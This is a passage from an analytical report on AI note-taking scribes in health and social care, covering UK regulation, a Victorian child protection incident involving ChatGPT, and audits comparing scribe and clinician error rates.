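Supporters of the July decision can reply that the critics are defending a fairly weak safeguard, because manufacturers certify Class I products themselves. In September, several weeks after the new guidance came out, the American company Commure (2026) announced that it had self-certified its scribe and registered it with the MHRA. Device status brings monitoring and reporting duties, and losing them matters, but a product can be registered without an outsider comparing its notes with the conversations.

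Treating every AI scribe as a medical device would not automatically bring in an independent assessor. Under the MHRA's classification rules, software that does not support diagnosis or monitoring generally falls into Class I, which does not require one. Even for the higher classes, the rules set no limit on omissions per note. A regulator could add accuracy tests, but they would be a new requirement.

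Certification also takes time and money, which is hardest on small suppliers. In *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, which announced a national commission on AI regulation, the government said that regulatory uncertainty was holding back note-taking tools. It also said that early tests suggested these tools could help emergency departments see more people. Delaying them has a downside if staff would otherwise write hurried notes from memory.

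Device law would also not cover most social care tools, because they have no medical purpose. For these tools, the pressure has to come from contracts, employers and care regulators. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care providers in England, may check whether a service has deployed technology safely, trained its staff and set up a way to report problems. These checks cover how an organisation manages a tool, so a well-run care home could pass them even if its AI scribe were inaccurate.

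The reply is a good argument against relying on device status, but a much weaker answer to the complaint about the signer, who still cannot measure how often the product fails.

### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported a year later. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, which also covers the commission's earlier research, reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation was enough to ensure safety and performance.

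The Commission proposed much of what the critics wanted. Manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would share responsibility, and contracts would state which risk controls the manufacturer and the provider would each maintain. One aim was to keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Health departments would produce a toolkit to help providers judge whether they were ready to use a product, and would work with other bodies to ensure patients could get redress for substandard care.

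For AI products that count as medical devices, the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes staged authorisation. A new model would start under close supervision and gain fuller approval as evidence accumulated. Monitoring would continue for as long as the model was in use, and the public could search for safety information, including adverse incidents. The Commission also wanted stronger enforcement powers, including fines. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomed a proposal for MHRA guidance on human factors. Under this guidance, manufacturers would consider how people actually use a product when designing and testing it.

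The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The Commission found that self-declared Class I status left regulators with a limited understanding of many products, and recommended updating the definition of a medical device. How much the recommendations change for scribes depends largely on this update, because the staged approval and lifelong monitoring will not apply to plain scribes unless the new definition includes them.

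## The case for keeping some conversations and documents away from these tools

Some people argue that no amount of checking makes a machine draft acceptable for the gravest work, such as a report asking a court to protect a child, an assessment of someone's mental capacity, or a conversation in which someone discloses abuse. For such work, they reject the assumption behind both sign-off and product testing that a language model may draft any document if somebody checks it well enough. Their best-documented example is a court report from Australia.

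### The doll in the court report

In about September 2023, a child protection worker in the state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report to the Children's Court about a young child. The child's parents faced charges relating to sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child from home under interim orders and now had to decide on longer-term arrangements. The fullest account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator.

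The report described how the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but later counted the same doll among the parents' strengths because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also reduced sexual violence to "alleged misconduct" and praised the care the adults had shown. The team manager reviewed it and signed it off. About a week after it went to court, a lawyer for the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing read it on the day of a hearing and noticed the strange language and the weak risk assessment. The department replaced the report, told the family and notified OVIC. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

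The worker, who later resigned, admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, for instance by turning bullet points into paragraphs. The worker denied entering personal details, but OVIC concluded that they probably had entered names, partly because removing and restoring every name would have used up the time saved. The family's details had therefore gone to OpenAI.

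The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. These were suspected uses, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether an odd passage came from ChatGPT or from the poor practice they had also found in the unit. One document described a home with empty pizza boxes, mildewed walls and a "musty odor", but the text doesn't show whether a worker observed any of this. The review might also have missed ChatGPT text that had been edited well. The reviewers thought none of the other cases had the same potential to distort the assessment of risk.

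OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles, on the accuracy and the security of personal information. Before the incident the department had no rules about generative AI and had blocked none of the tools. In September 2024 OVIC served it with a compliance notice, and disobeying such a notice is a criminal offence. The department had to ban child protection staff from using web-based AI text tools for work, block 15 named products including ChatGPT, Claude and Grammarly, watch for similar ones, and block Microsoft 365 Copilot. It had to keep the blocks until 5 November 2026 and report on them every six months.

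The department accepted the breaches but called the incident isolated. It also said the investigation had not found staff using generative AI for sensitive work, but OVIC replied that it had found staff doing so. When a member of the state's upper house asked in October 2024 whether the department had complied, the children's minister said it was acting on OVIC's recommendations. Asked to guarantee that the department had identified every affected document, she said she had put the same question to officials but gave no guarantee, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024).

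There is little public evidence of how well the blocks worked. The compliance-monitoring pages of OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) cover matters such as staff vetting and late replies to information requests, but do not mention the notice. Under the notice's original terms, the duty to keep the blocks ended last month. OVIC never meant the ban to be permanent, and said that better models or controls might justify a change, which the department could apply for with "the highest standards of verifiable evidence". By February 2026 it was telling a committee of the Parliament of Victoria (2026) that it wanted to help agencies understand these tools and develop uses for them.

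### Writing as part of the judgement

Some social workers object to handing over the drafting even when the draft is accurate. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, describe writing as part of how social workers carry out assessments and form professional judgements. A worker writing the passage on parenting herself would have had to decide what the doll meant, whereas a worker reading a finished draft only has to find its conclusion plausible.

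Mental capacity assessments may be an even better example of conversations to keep away from these tools. In England and Wales, the assessor asks whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The evidence is often how the person answers. Suppose Joan Pritchard is in hospital, and a social worker asks what might go wrong if she went home without help. Joan says, "The stairs. No, Carol does those. What was it you asked me?" A model could easily write, "Joan identified the stairs as a risk." Joan did mention the stairs, but the note leaves out her confusion and makes her answer look like evidence that she understood.

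This argument has less force against transcription. An assessor with Joan's exact words in front of her might think harder about them than one working from memory. The argument also depends on the prediction that workers who write their own analysis make better decisions than workers who edit a draft, which neither OVIC nor Meers and colleagues tested. And the ChatGPT of 2023 was far weaker than current models, which might well detect the contradiction about the doll. Detecting it would remove that error, but the worker would still not have had to think about the doll.

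### Errors nobody can undo

If the council wrongly ends Joan's morning visits, it can restart them after a complaint, although it can't undo a fall in the meantime. Decisions about children can be permanent. A court may return a child to someone who then harms her because it underestimated the risk, or overestimate the risk and approve an adoption, which English judges will almost never reverse. In *Webster v Norfolk* (2009), the Court of Appeal let the adoptions of three children stand although new medical evidence suggested an innocent cause for the injury that had led to their removal.

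Suppose a tool puts a serious error into one draft in 200, and reviewers catch nine out of ten of these errors. One document in 2,000 would still contain a serious error after review. A council might accept that rate for notes of routine visits, where someone has a fair chance of noticing and correcting the error later. It would be much harder to accept for reports on whether a child should go home.

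But social workers make serious errors without software, as the poor practice in the Victorian unit suggests. The permanence of the harm is a good reason to demand strong evidence before using a model for such reports. It supports a lasting ban only if the model's drafts make the final documents worse than those written without a model, or if nobody can show that they don't.

### Whether people can refuse

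A parent under investigation may think that refusing to be recorded will look suspicious. Joan may worry about annoying the person who decides whether she keeps her care. UK data protection law requires consent to be freely given, and treats it as doubtful when a public authority has much more power than the person it is asking. Councils therefore usually rely on their public duties as the legal basis for handling such information, so when a social worker asks "Do you mind if I record this?", the question may be a courtesy with no legal effect.

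Stephen Morgan told CELCIS that Dumfries and Galloway gives the public leaflets about its AI scribe and that very few people have expressed serious concern. That is encouraging, but people who felt unable to refuse would also have kept quiet. A better test would be whether some people refuse the scribe and still get the same service from a worker who takes notes by hand.

In England, specially trained interviewers already record many children's accounts of abuse on video for use in criminal cases, partly to preserve the child's exact words. The objection to recording disclosures of abuse therefore applies only to recording by default, in an ordinary conversation, with a commercial tool whose main output is a summary.

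### What carers thought was fair

Meers and colleagues tested carers' reactions to these tools in an experiment with 1,127 people in England, of whom 1,102 passed an attention check. Each participant read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during a needs assessment at home. In one version, the social worker typed notes on a laptop. In another, software recorded the conversation and wrote a summary, which the social worker checked and corrected. In the third, the social worker used the same software but relied on the summary without checking it. Participants then rated nine statements about fairness on a five-point scale.

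| Average agreement that the process... | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

Carers rated the unchecked summary below both typed notes and the checked summary on eight of the nine statements. Typed notes scored higher than the checked summary on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only necessary information, but the two didn't differ significantly on the other six statements. Switching from typing to AI recording lowered the average privacy rating more than removing the check did. Human review therefore seems to reassure people about the decision without fully answering their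 objection to the recording. The scenarios changed the recording and the AI together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The experiment measured perceived fairness, not accuracy. People in the checked version were told that the social worker had made any necessary corrections, but real reviewers may miss errors. The description of the meeting also does not mention whether anyone asked Alex's permission. An assessment for mobility problems is very different from a child protection inquiry, so we can't tell from the results whether the same carers would accept a checked summary there. The sample came from an online panel and is not representative.

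From the participants' written comments, the researchers identified four attitudes:

- *Enthusiasts* expected better records and more attention for the person, but still wanted a human check.
- *Cautious adopters* accepted the tools on conditions. They wanted consent, human decisions, and a chance for the person to see and correct the summary.
- *Pragmatists* had misgivings but thought that pressure on services made the tools inevitable.
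- *Resistant* participants thought that software would miss emotion and body language. They rarely objected to AI everywhere, but did object to it in social care or in needs assessments.

The paper does not say how many people held each attitude. The cautious adopters' conditions are the most useful part for anyone writing a policy, because a service can meet them. One participant wanted the person being assessed to receive the summary automatically and have a chance to correct it.

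### What a ban might cause

Supporters of approved tools reply that a ban leads staff to use other tools in secret. There is some evidence for this in Victoria, where nearly 900 of the department's employees, about 13% of the workforce, opened the ChatGPT website on work devices in the second half of 2023. When the chief information officer emailed them to ask for examples of safe use, ten replied. The worker's team had known about the ChatGPT drafts for at least three months before the incident came to light.

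These figures show that many staff will try a tool without waiting for approval. They can't show that bans cause secret use, because the department had not banned ChatGPT at that point. An employer may also learn very little about such use. The department's logs recorded visits to the website but not what anyone typed there, and they would have missed any use on a personal phone. OVIC's blocks don't cover personal devices either, so a worker determined to save an hour on a court report could still write it at home with a private account, where the family's details would be less secure than in a product the department had vetted.

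Approved tools can still make errors. The Victorian department accepted that poorly checked output could damage records even when it came from a secure, approved system such as its own version of Copilot.

The other reply is that records staff write without help can also have gaps. Someone who takes over a case from a colleague who has left may find nothing on file about last month's visit. Morgan deliberately started his pilot in the adult support and protection team, which does complex statutory work and had many vacancies. A ban on AI in protection work would have excluded this team, which perhaps needed help most. He reported savings of up to nine hours a week on average, and staff told him they were getting on top of their case recording for the first time in a long while. But these savings come from the council's own account of its pilot.

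Morgan also wants first-line managers to check that records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. The first check is sensible, but the second could backfire if managers concentrate on style. The Victorian lawyer became suspicious partly because of the report's unusual language, and she too might have missed the mistake about the doll in a smoother report.

### Where employers draw the line

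Employers doing similar work take very different positions. In Dumfries and Galloway, staff may use the scribe in any face-to-face or virtual meeting, including initial referral discussions, child planning meetings and a chat with a child about school. Morgan instead limits the tool's task, calling it a Dictaphone with a typist built in and saying that the council does not ask it to analyse anything.

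Victoria's list of blocked products includes Copilot, but New Zealand's children's ministry, Oranga Tamariki (2026), lists Copilot Chat as a tool for minutes, summaries and help with documents, after security and privacy checks. The ministry does not specify in its list whether staff may use it on case records, which is what a child protection worker most needs to know. The ministry also planned a June 2026 pilot of an assistant that finds practice guidance for staff, which need not involve any family's file. Aroturuki Tamariki, the country's independent children's monitor, proposed a narrower rule that would let staff use Copilot for "certain everyday, back-office activities" (Best, 2026).

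Professional standards are less helpful for deciding which particular documents to keep away from these tools. Morgan bases his editing rule on the code of the Scottish Social Services Council, which registers social workers and expects accurate, transparent records, but that duty applies however a worker produces the record. Andrew Reece's warning about losing the thinking that goes into writing suggests that workers should do the analysis themselves, but it doesn't settle which documents this covers. Social workers also disagree about which uses are suitable.

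A service could combine these positions in a rule graded by what happens if the document is wrong. One version might look like this:

| Work | What the tool may do |
|---|---|
| Team minutes, finding policy guidance | Draft or search, with an ordinary read-through |
| Routine visit notes and letters | Record with a real option to refuse, and draft for the worker to edit |
| Needs assessments | Draft the factual sections only. The worker writes the analysis, and the person gets a copy to correct |
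| Court reports on children, capacity assessments, disclosures of abuse | No drafting or summarising, until strong evidence supports a change |

The rule has to be definite. After the incident, the Victorian department's guidance told staff to avoid AI for child protection queries but also to weigh the risks and benefits themselves. OVIC thought the second instruction weakened the first. A worker with a report due in the morning is unlikely to make that assessment well.

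Even a definite rule can fail if it is based only on a document's title, because an error in a routine visit note can still reach a judge through a court report that a social worker wrote without the tool. Conversations can also change without warning. A child talking about school may say that someone at home hurts her, and a worker who reaches over to switch off the recording phone could make her stop. It would probably be better to let the recording run, store it securely, and have the worker write up what the child said without a model's summary.

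## How often the notes are wrong, and why published rates disagree

The error rate in AI scribes' drafts strongly affects how much checking the drafts need and whether some work should stay off limits to AI scribes. But published rates vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries by language models, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for hallucinations alone.

Part of this spread comes from real differences between products and tasks, but a good deal of it comes from how researchers count errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) kept the notes the same and changed only the reviewer's instructions, and the share counted as flawed rose from 28% to 97%.

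### A census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI. They did not test any product of their own, but they have a commercial interest in persuading buyers that evaluation matters. In June and August 2026 they ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C, and collected 565 notes.

In 57 of the consultations, UK clinicians talked to actors. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40, so none involved a real patient. In 30 of the 40 it wrote, the team deliberately included details of the kind that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received audio. Scribe A received a transcript and wrote up each consultation in two templates, so it produced half the notes.

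The team used language models both to find possible errors and to challenge them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, looking for one known type of error on each of eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each read the full note and transcript for those 5,898, with instructions to reject any proposal they defensibly could. When they disagreed, a third model decided. This left 618 proposed errors, about one in ten of those pursued.

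Those 618 verified findings came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Different passes often found the same mistake, and the team estimates the findings represent about 265 distinct errors. This double counting doesn't affect the 31.3% figure.

The lack of a patient record did affect the share of flawed notes. When a name was inaudible or nobody mentioned the patient's sex, the scribes sometimes made one up, and they turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. A scribe connected to a record system could look up the name and sex and would know the date of the visit. Excluding the invented names and sexes lowers the share of flawed notes to 27.3%, and excluding the invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8%. Connected scribes might do better or worse than this, because access to the record could prevent other errors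 or cause new ones, such as presenting last year's facts as current.

The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the UK recordings and 28.3% for the American visits, but 18.3% for the scripts with traps and 13.5% for the ten scripts without them. The scripts with traps therefore didn't inflate the overall rate. Scribe A had errors in 21.3% of its notes, compared with 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but these differences are harder to interpret because A didn't have to recognize speech.

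Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which proposals had passed verification. A doctor on the team agreed with 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician from outside the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. They also judged as real errors all 13 proposals they saw that the models had rated important but rejected. The samples are too small to show whether the census misses many errors that clinicians would count or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags.

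### What the scribes got wrong

The largest group of findings, 111 from 33 consultations, concerned allergies and medication. One clinician told a patient to take up to two 500mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, and someone who later read the note might have withheld it.

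Invented identities came next, with 93 findings. A man who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman", and a patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. These errors are fairly easy to spot, but like the aspirin allergy, they occurred because the scribe filled a gap with something specific instead of leaving it blank.

Scribes B and C also wrote up telephone calls as though somebody had examined the patient. This happened in ten consultations and produced 42 findings. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section describing the rash. A doctor who reads that section later will mistake the patient's description for something a clinician saw.

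All three products recorded plans as already carried out. One note recorded an ECG (a heart tracing) as performed in clinic that day, when the patient was still waiting for reception to arrange it. Another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as prescriptions for both. Of the 46 findings in two groups of errors like these, 44 had the top severity grade. These errors are dangerous because the next person has no reason to follow up a task recorded as complete.

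In one unusual case, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. The note read "Thumb spica applied", which is the medical name for the splint. This is a distortion, because the clinician did mention the splint, but it fits none of the categories in the published classifications that the team used. Both A and B made the mistake. Its frequency is unknown, because all 11 findings came from that single consultation and amount to about two distinct errors.

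Some faults appeared in only one product. In 53 findings, all from Scribe A, the note left out a diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the advice for it without naming any illness. The fault appeared in both of A's templates, so it probably comes from how the product formats notes. A buyer could find a fault like that in an afternoon of testing, and the supplier could probably fix it for every customer at once.

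The team graded 476 of the 617 findings, about three-quarters, as critical, meaning they could plausibly change care or affect safety. That share doesn't apply to all scribe errors, because the filters had already removed most of the trivial ones.

### The same notes under different instructions

Fox and colleagues used about a fifth of the material, 115 notes with 1,295 proposed errors, to test how much their own strictness mattered. Claude Opus 5 had already judged these proposals under the strict instruction, which was to reject a proposal if the note's wording was a paraphrase, a normal convention, a justified clinical inference or clinically immaterial, or if the model was uncertain. It accepted 121 proposals, or 9.3%.

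They then gave the same model the same notes, transcripts and settings, and changed only the instruction. The model was now to accept a proposed error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. It accepted 1,023 proposals, or 79.0%, including 902 it had previously rejected, and it reversed none of its earlier acceptances. The team calls this instruction lenient because it sets a lower bar for accepting a proposed error, though this means that many more errors are counted against the scribe.

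| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The number of notes flagged also depended on the reviewer. GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many as Claude under the same strict instruction, while adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude barely changed the total.

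The strict panel accepted 4.3% of the proposed errors involving text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. This gap shows the effect of the instruction. A misplaced sentence is easy to defend because the information is present and correct, but most people would still want to move it before filing the note.

Neither instruction gives the true rate. The strict one roughly counts notes that nobody could defend, while the lenient one counts notes that somebody would want to improve. The 97% figure is probably more useful to a manager working out how much editing time staff need. The strict figure is a better start for a manager deciding whether to suspend a product, though she would also want to know how many of the errors were serious. Both figures leave out any error that Claude didn't propose at the start, and the team didn't measure how many it missed.

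Suppliers' researchers have run into the same problem. When Vachhani and colleagues (2026), cited by Fox and colleagues, counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the conversation, the share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. Human reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. When another team asked ten clinicians whether flagged errors were genuine, the clinicians' agreement scored only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

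A supplier that quotes an error rate should have to explain what it counted as an error. One company advertised that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted missing information as a defect only when the gap was major or critical.

### Five other audits

Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A junior doctor and a researcher playing the patient read each script aloud to two commercial AI scribes, and the doctors then checked the drafts for errors.

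In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), fifty doctors checked notes at a much finer scale, sentence by sentence. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The notes came from 18 experiments, each using a different prompt or method on 25 mock GP consultations. The supplier TORTUS presents the study as its own work and says it used GPT-4, which is now a very old model.

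Only one of the five audits involved real patients. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 doctors in California to rate drafts from their own clinics in the summer of 2024. The doctors rated 356 of the 7,545 notes the AI scribe wrote during the pilot.

According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

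Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all work for the supplier of the scribe they tested, compared the scribe's notes with clinicians' notes on 385 simulated consultations in five countries. Fox and colleagues report counting errors once with an automated reviewer and once with clinicians working unaided.

| Study | Design | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro | Simulated. Two scribes, 44 drafts | Draft note | 70% had at least one error, with an average of 2.9 errors per draft |
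| Asgari and colleagues | Simulated, vendor-affiliated. GPT-4, 450 notes | Sentence | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated, 3.45% of transcript sentences wrongly omitted |
| Taylor and colleagues | Real visits. One scribe, 356 drafts, rated by the doctors who saw the patients | Draft note | 18% had an omission, 11.5% a hallucination, 5.3% an error that risked serious harm |
| Reddy and colleagues, via HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* | Simulated. 11 scribes and 18 clinicians, five visits | Quality score out of 50 | Clinicians scored higher on all five visits, by 43.8 to 20.3 at the widest |
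| Bergman and colleagues, via Fox and colleagues | Simulated, vendor-affiliated. One scribe, 385 consultations | Note | 24.4% had an error according to the automated reviewer, 6.2% according to clinicians |

The doctors in California gave full marks to 68% of their drafts, so they found something wrong with about 32%, less than half of Biro's 70%. Biro's junior doctors had just read the script aloud, whereas the Californians usually rated a draft about four hours after the visit and may have forgotten details. The Californians also counted an omission only if they would have recorded the information themselves. Their 32% almost matches the 31.3% in the census, but mostly by chance, because a busy doctor's memory and a panel of adversarial language models are very different standards.

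Doctors rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it might do if nobody corrected it. A false statement that the patient had diabetes got a 4. Leaving out a discussion of home safety and assisted living got a 3, although that discussion could be the most important part of the note for a social worker.

Three of these audits are getting old, so their rates are a poor guide to products now on sale. Biro submitted the results in August 2024, the Californian pilot ended that month, and Asgari's team used GPT-4. The census tested products that were on the market this summer and still found errors in many of their notes.

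### From a rate per sentence to a rate per note

A hallucination rate of 1.47% sounds reassuring, but it is a rate per sentence. The 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences, or 28.9 each on average. If *p* is the chance that a sentence is wrong and *n* is the number of sentences in a note, then:

share of notes with an error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.0147 and *n* = 28.9, the result is about 35%, so a scribe that hallucinates in fewer than 2 sentences in 100 could still put a hallucination into about one note in three.

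The calculation assumes that every note is of average length, that every sentence is equally likely to be wrong, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The last assumption is false. In one of the 18 experiments, the model turned the transcript into a list of facts, then wrote the note from the list. Its 25 notes contained 54 of the study's 191 hallucinated sentences. Leaving that experiment out lowers the estimate to about 28%, and any further clustering of errors in the same notes would lower it more. At most 42% of the notes could have had a hallucinated sentence, if each one was in a different note.

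Asgari and colleagues classed 84 of the hallucinations as major because they could change the diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. On the same assumptions, about 17% of notes would contain a major hallucination. Omissions look much worse when counted per note, because a transcript averages about 110 sentences, far more than a note. At a rate of 3.45% per transcript sentence, 98% of notes would leave out something relevant, and 47% would leave out something major.

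So a supplier could honestly quote 1.47% and a critic 98% from the same study. Joan Pritchard has only one assessment, so the rate per document matters more to her than the rate per sentence.

Other studies measure errors in different units. In the Australian outpatient trial *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the 43 staff who answered a survey had come across a hallucination. This is a rate per clinician over the 16-week trial. Converting it to a rate per note would require knowing how many notes each clinician read and how closely.

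### Why the share of omissions varies so much

Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one of Biro's scribes and 54% for the other. In two earlier studies that Fox and colleagues cite, the share was 76.3% for five scribes and 86.3% for ChatGPT-4 working from transcripts. In the census it was only 23.1%.

The low figure doesn't mean that the scribes in the census omitted less, because omissions' share of errors also depends on how many other errors there are. If a scribe makes one omission and one fabrication in every note, omissions are half of its errors. If the supplier then eliminates the fabrications, omissions become 100% of its errors, although the scribe leaves out no more than before. The share of notes with at least one omission doesn't depend on other errors, and it was 15.4% in the census, close to the 18% that the Californian doctors reported.

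The strict instruction also led the panel to reject a larger share of proposed omissions than of most other kinds of error, though it rejected slightly more of the proposals about misplaced text and plans written up as done. The panel accepted 32.2% of the proposals about wrong doses and other values and 24.6% of those about fabrications, but only 6.1% of those about omissions. A reviewer can confirm that a note invents a drug by searching the transcript for it, but to confirm an omission, the reviewer must also decide that the note should have mentioned the missing fact. That decision is usually open to dispute, so a reviewer told to reject anything arguable will usually reject the omission.

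The team had GPT-5.5, one of the two models on the panel, recheck 40 of the rejected omissions. It classed 17 of the missing facts as immaterial and nine as unnecessary in that kind of note. In ten cases the fact was in the note under a different heading. If a draft about Joan mentions her falls under "Home environment" and leaves "Falls history" blank, the census would count the falls as recorded, but an auditor who expects each fact in its proper section would count an omission. The model marked three more omissions as wrongly rejected, but a doctor on the team later disagreed about all three. In the last case, the supposedly missing fact was not in the transcript.

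Strictness can't explain the whole difference. Omissions were 31.1% of the errors that Claude proposed in the sample of 115 notes, so they would have stayed well below 54% even if the reviewers had accepted every proposed error. The rest must come from differences in the products, the consultations and the way each team searched. A doctor who has just taken part in a conversation may notice gaps that a model doesn't propose. Products do differ, because the same reviewers applied the same standard to both of Biro's scribes and found omission shares 29 percentage points apart, though each share was based on just over 60 errors.

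The share of errors that are omissions also depends on how serious an omission must be to count. Omissions made up 90% of all the faulty sentences that Asgari's doctors marked, but 77% of the major ones.

### Notes written by people

Researchers often grade a scribe by comparing its note with one that a clinician wrote for the same consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the census, checked 98 of these reference notes against their transcripts and found at least one material difference in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in the UK collection and 7.1 in the American one.

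Missing facts were the most common problem in the UK notes. Some notes also stated a tentative diagnosis as certain, as when a clinician's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a firm diagnosis of a bruise. A scribe scored against such notes could lose marks for correctly recording something the clinician had left out, or for keeping the clinician's "I think".

This 100% and the census's 31.3% come from different checks, so they don't show that scribes are three times as reliable as clinicians. The check on the reference notes counted omissions that a clinician may have made on purpose to keep the note short. Clinicians can also write down things they saw, which no transcript contains. Nobody has checked human notes with the census's procedure.

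Asgari's team compared their GPT-4 notes with earlier research in which notes by people averaged at least one error and four omissions. Across all 18 experiments, the GPT-4 notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, and the team concluded that their best prompts brought major errors below the human rate. The two sets of figures look similar, but different reviewers counted them, and the census shows how much counts can depend on the reviewer.

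Comparisons are more informative when the same reviewers judge both kinds of note for the same consultation. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the supplier Suki AI, found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the doctors', according to Fox and colleagues. The reviewers were probably counting other things as hallucinations too, since they found them in a fifth of the doctors' notes, but they applied the same standard to both groups.

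In Reddy's study, the clinicians clearly outperformed the scribes. The largest gap was in thoroughness, where the scribes scored 1.23 points lower on a five-point scale. The recordings were demanding. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the five visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both speakers wore masks. The clinicians were also writing for a study, perhaps more carefully than they would at the end of a long clinic.

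The Australian trial instead compared the AI scribe's notes with clinicians' ordinary records. The scribe's notes scored higher, averaging 37.06 out of 40 against 34.56, and did best on organisation and thoroughness. But the trial compared only 18 pairs of notes, and one senior doctor on the project team scored them all. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison with human scribes, who write notes for doctors, in 710 emergency visits. Quality was similar for adult patients, but the AI-assisted notes were worse for children.

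Quality scores are a crude way to look for errors, because a note can score well for organisation, brevity and clarity and still contain the wrong dose. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) rated the notes of six scribes as good to excellent on four simulated visits, but none was consistently free of errors. The scores may also depend heavily on who gives them. Reddy's team, Palm's team and the Australians all used versions of the same questionnaire, and in an older study of 220 emergency notes, two ratings of the same note barely correlated (0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

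Claims that AI notes are better or worse overall than human ones therefore go beyond the evidence. Whether AI scribes are more thorough seems to depend on whether the clinicians they are compared with were writing for a study or for an ordinary clinic. The results on accuracy are more consistent. Clinicians scored higher in Reddy's, Palm's and the Australian comparisons, although the Australian gap was only 0.17 of a point out of five. Reddy's team and the Australian researchers judged the AI drafts before any professional had corrected them. The accuracy of the note after sign-off matters more to a service, and it depends on how many of the draft's errors the professional finds.

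## Whether the people who sign catch the errors

The social worker opens the draft of Joan Pritchard's visit at six o'clock, after seeing two more people. One line reads, "Joan can get in the bath without help." If she remembers Joan saying the opposite, she will probably notice the error, because reading the line prompts her memory. The draft also leaves out the two falls. To catch that omission, she has to remember the falls unprompted and then notice that they are missing.

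Recalling something unprompted is generally harder than recognising it. Biro suggests that omissions may therefore be the hardest errors for clinicians to find, especially if they see several more patients before reviewing the note. They also mix up the later visits with the earlier one. By the end of the day, a social worker may remember a conversation about falls but not who had fallen. Some reviews happen even later. When doctors in California assessed their own drafts for Taylor and colleagues, they made a quarter of the assessments at least 21 hours after the visit.

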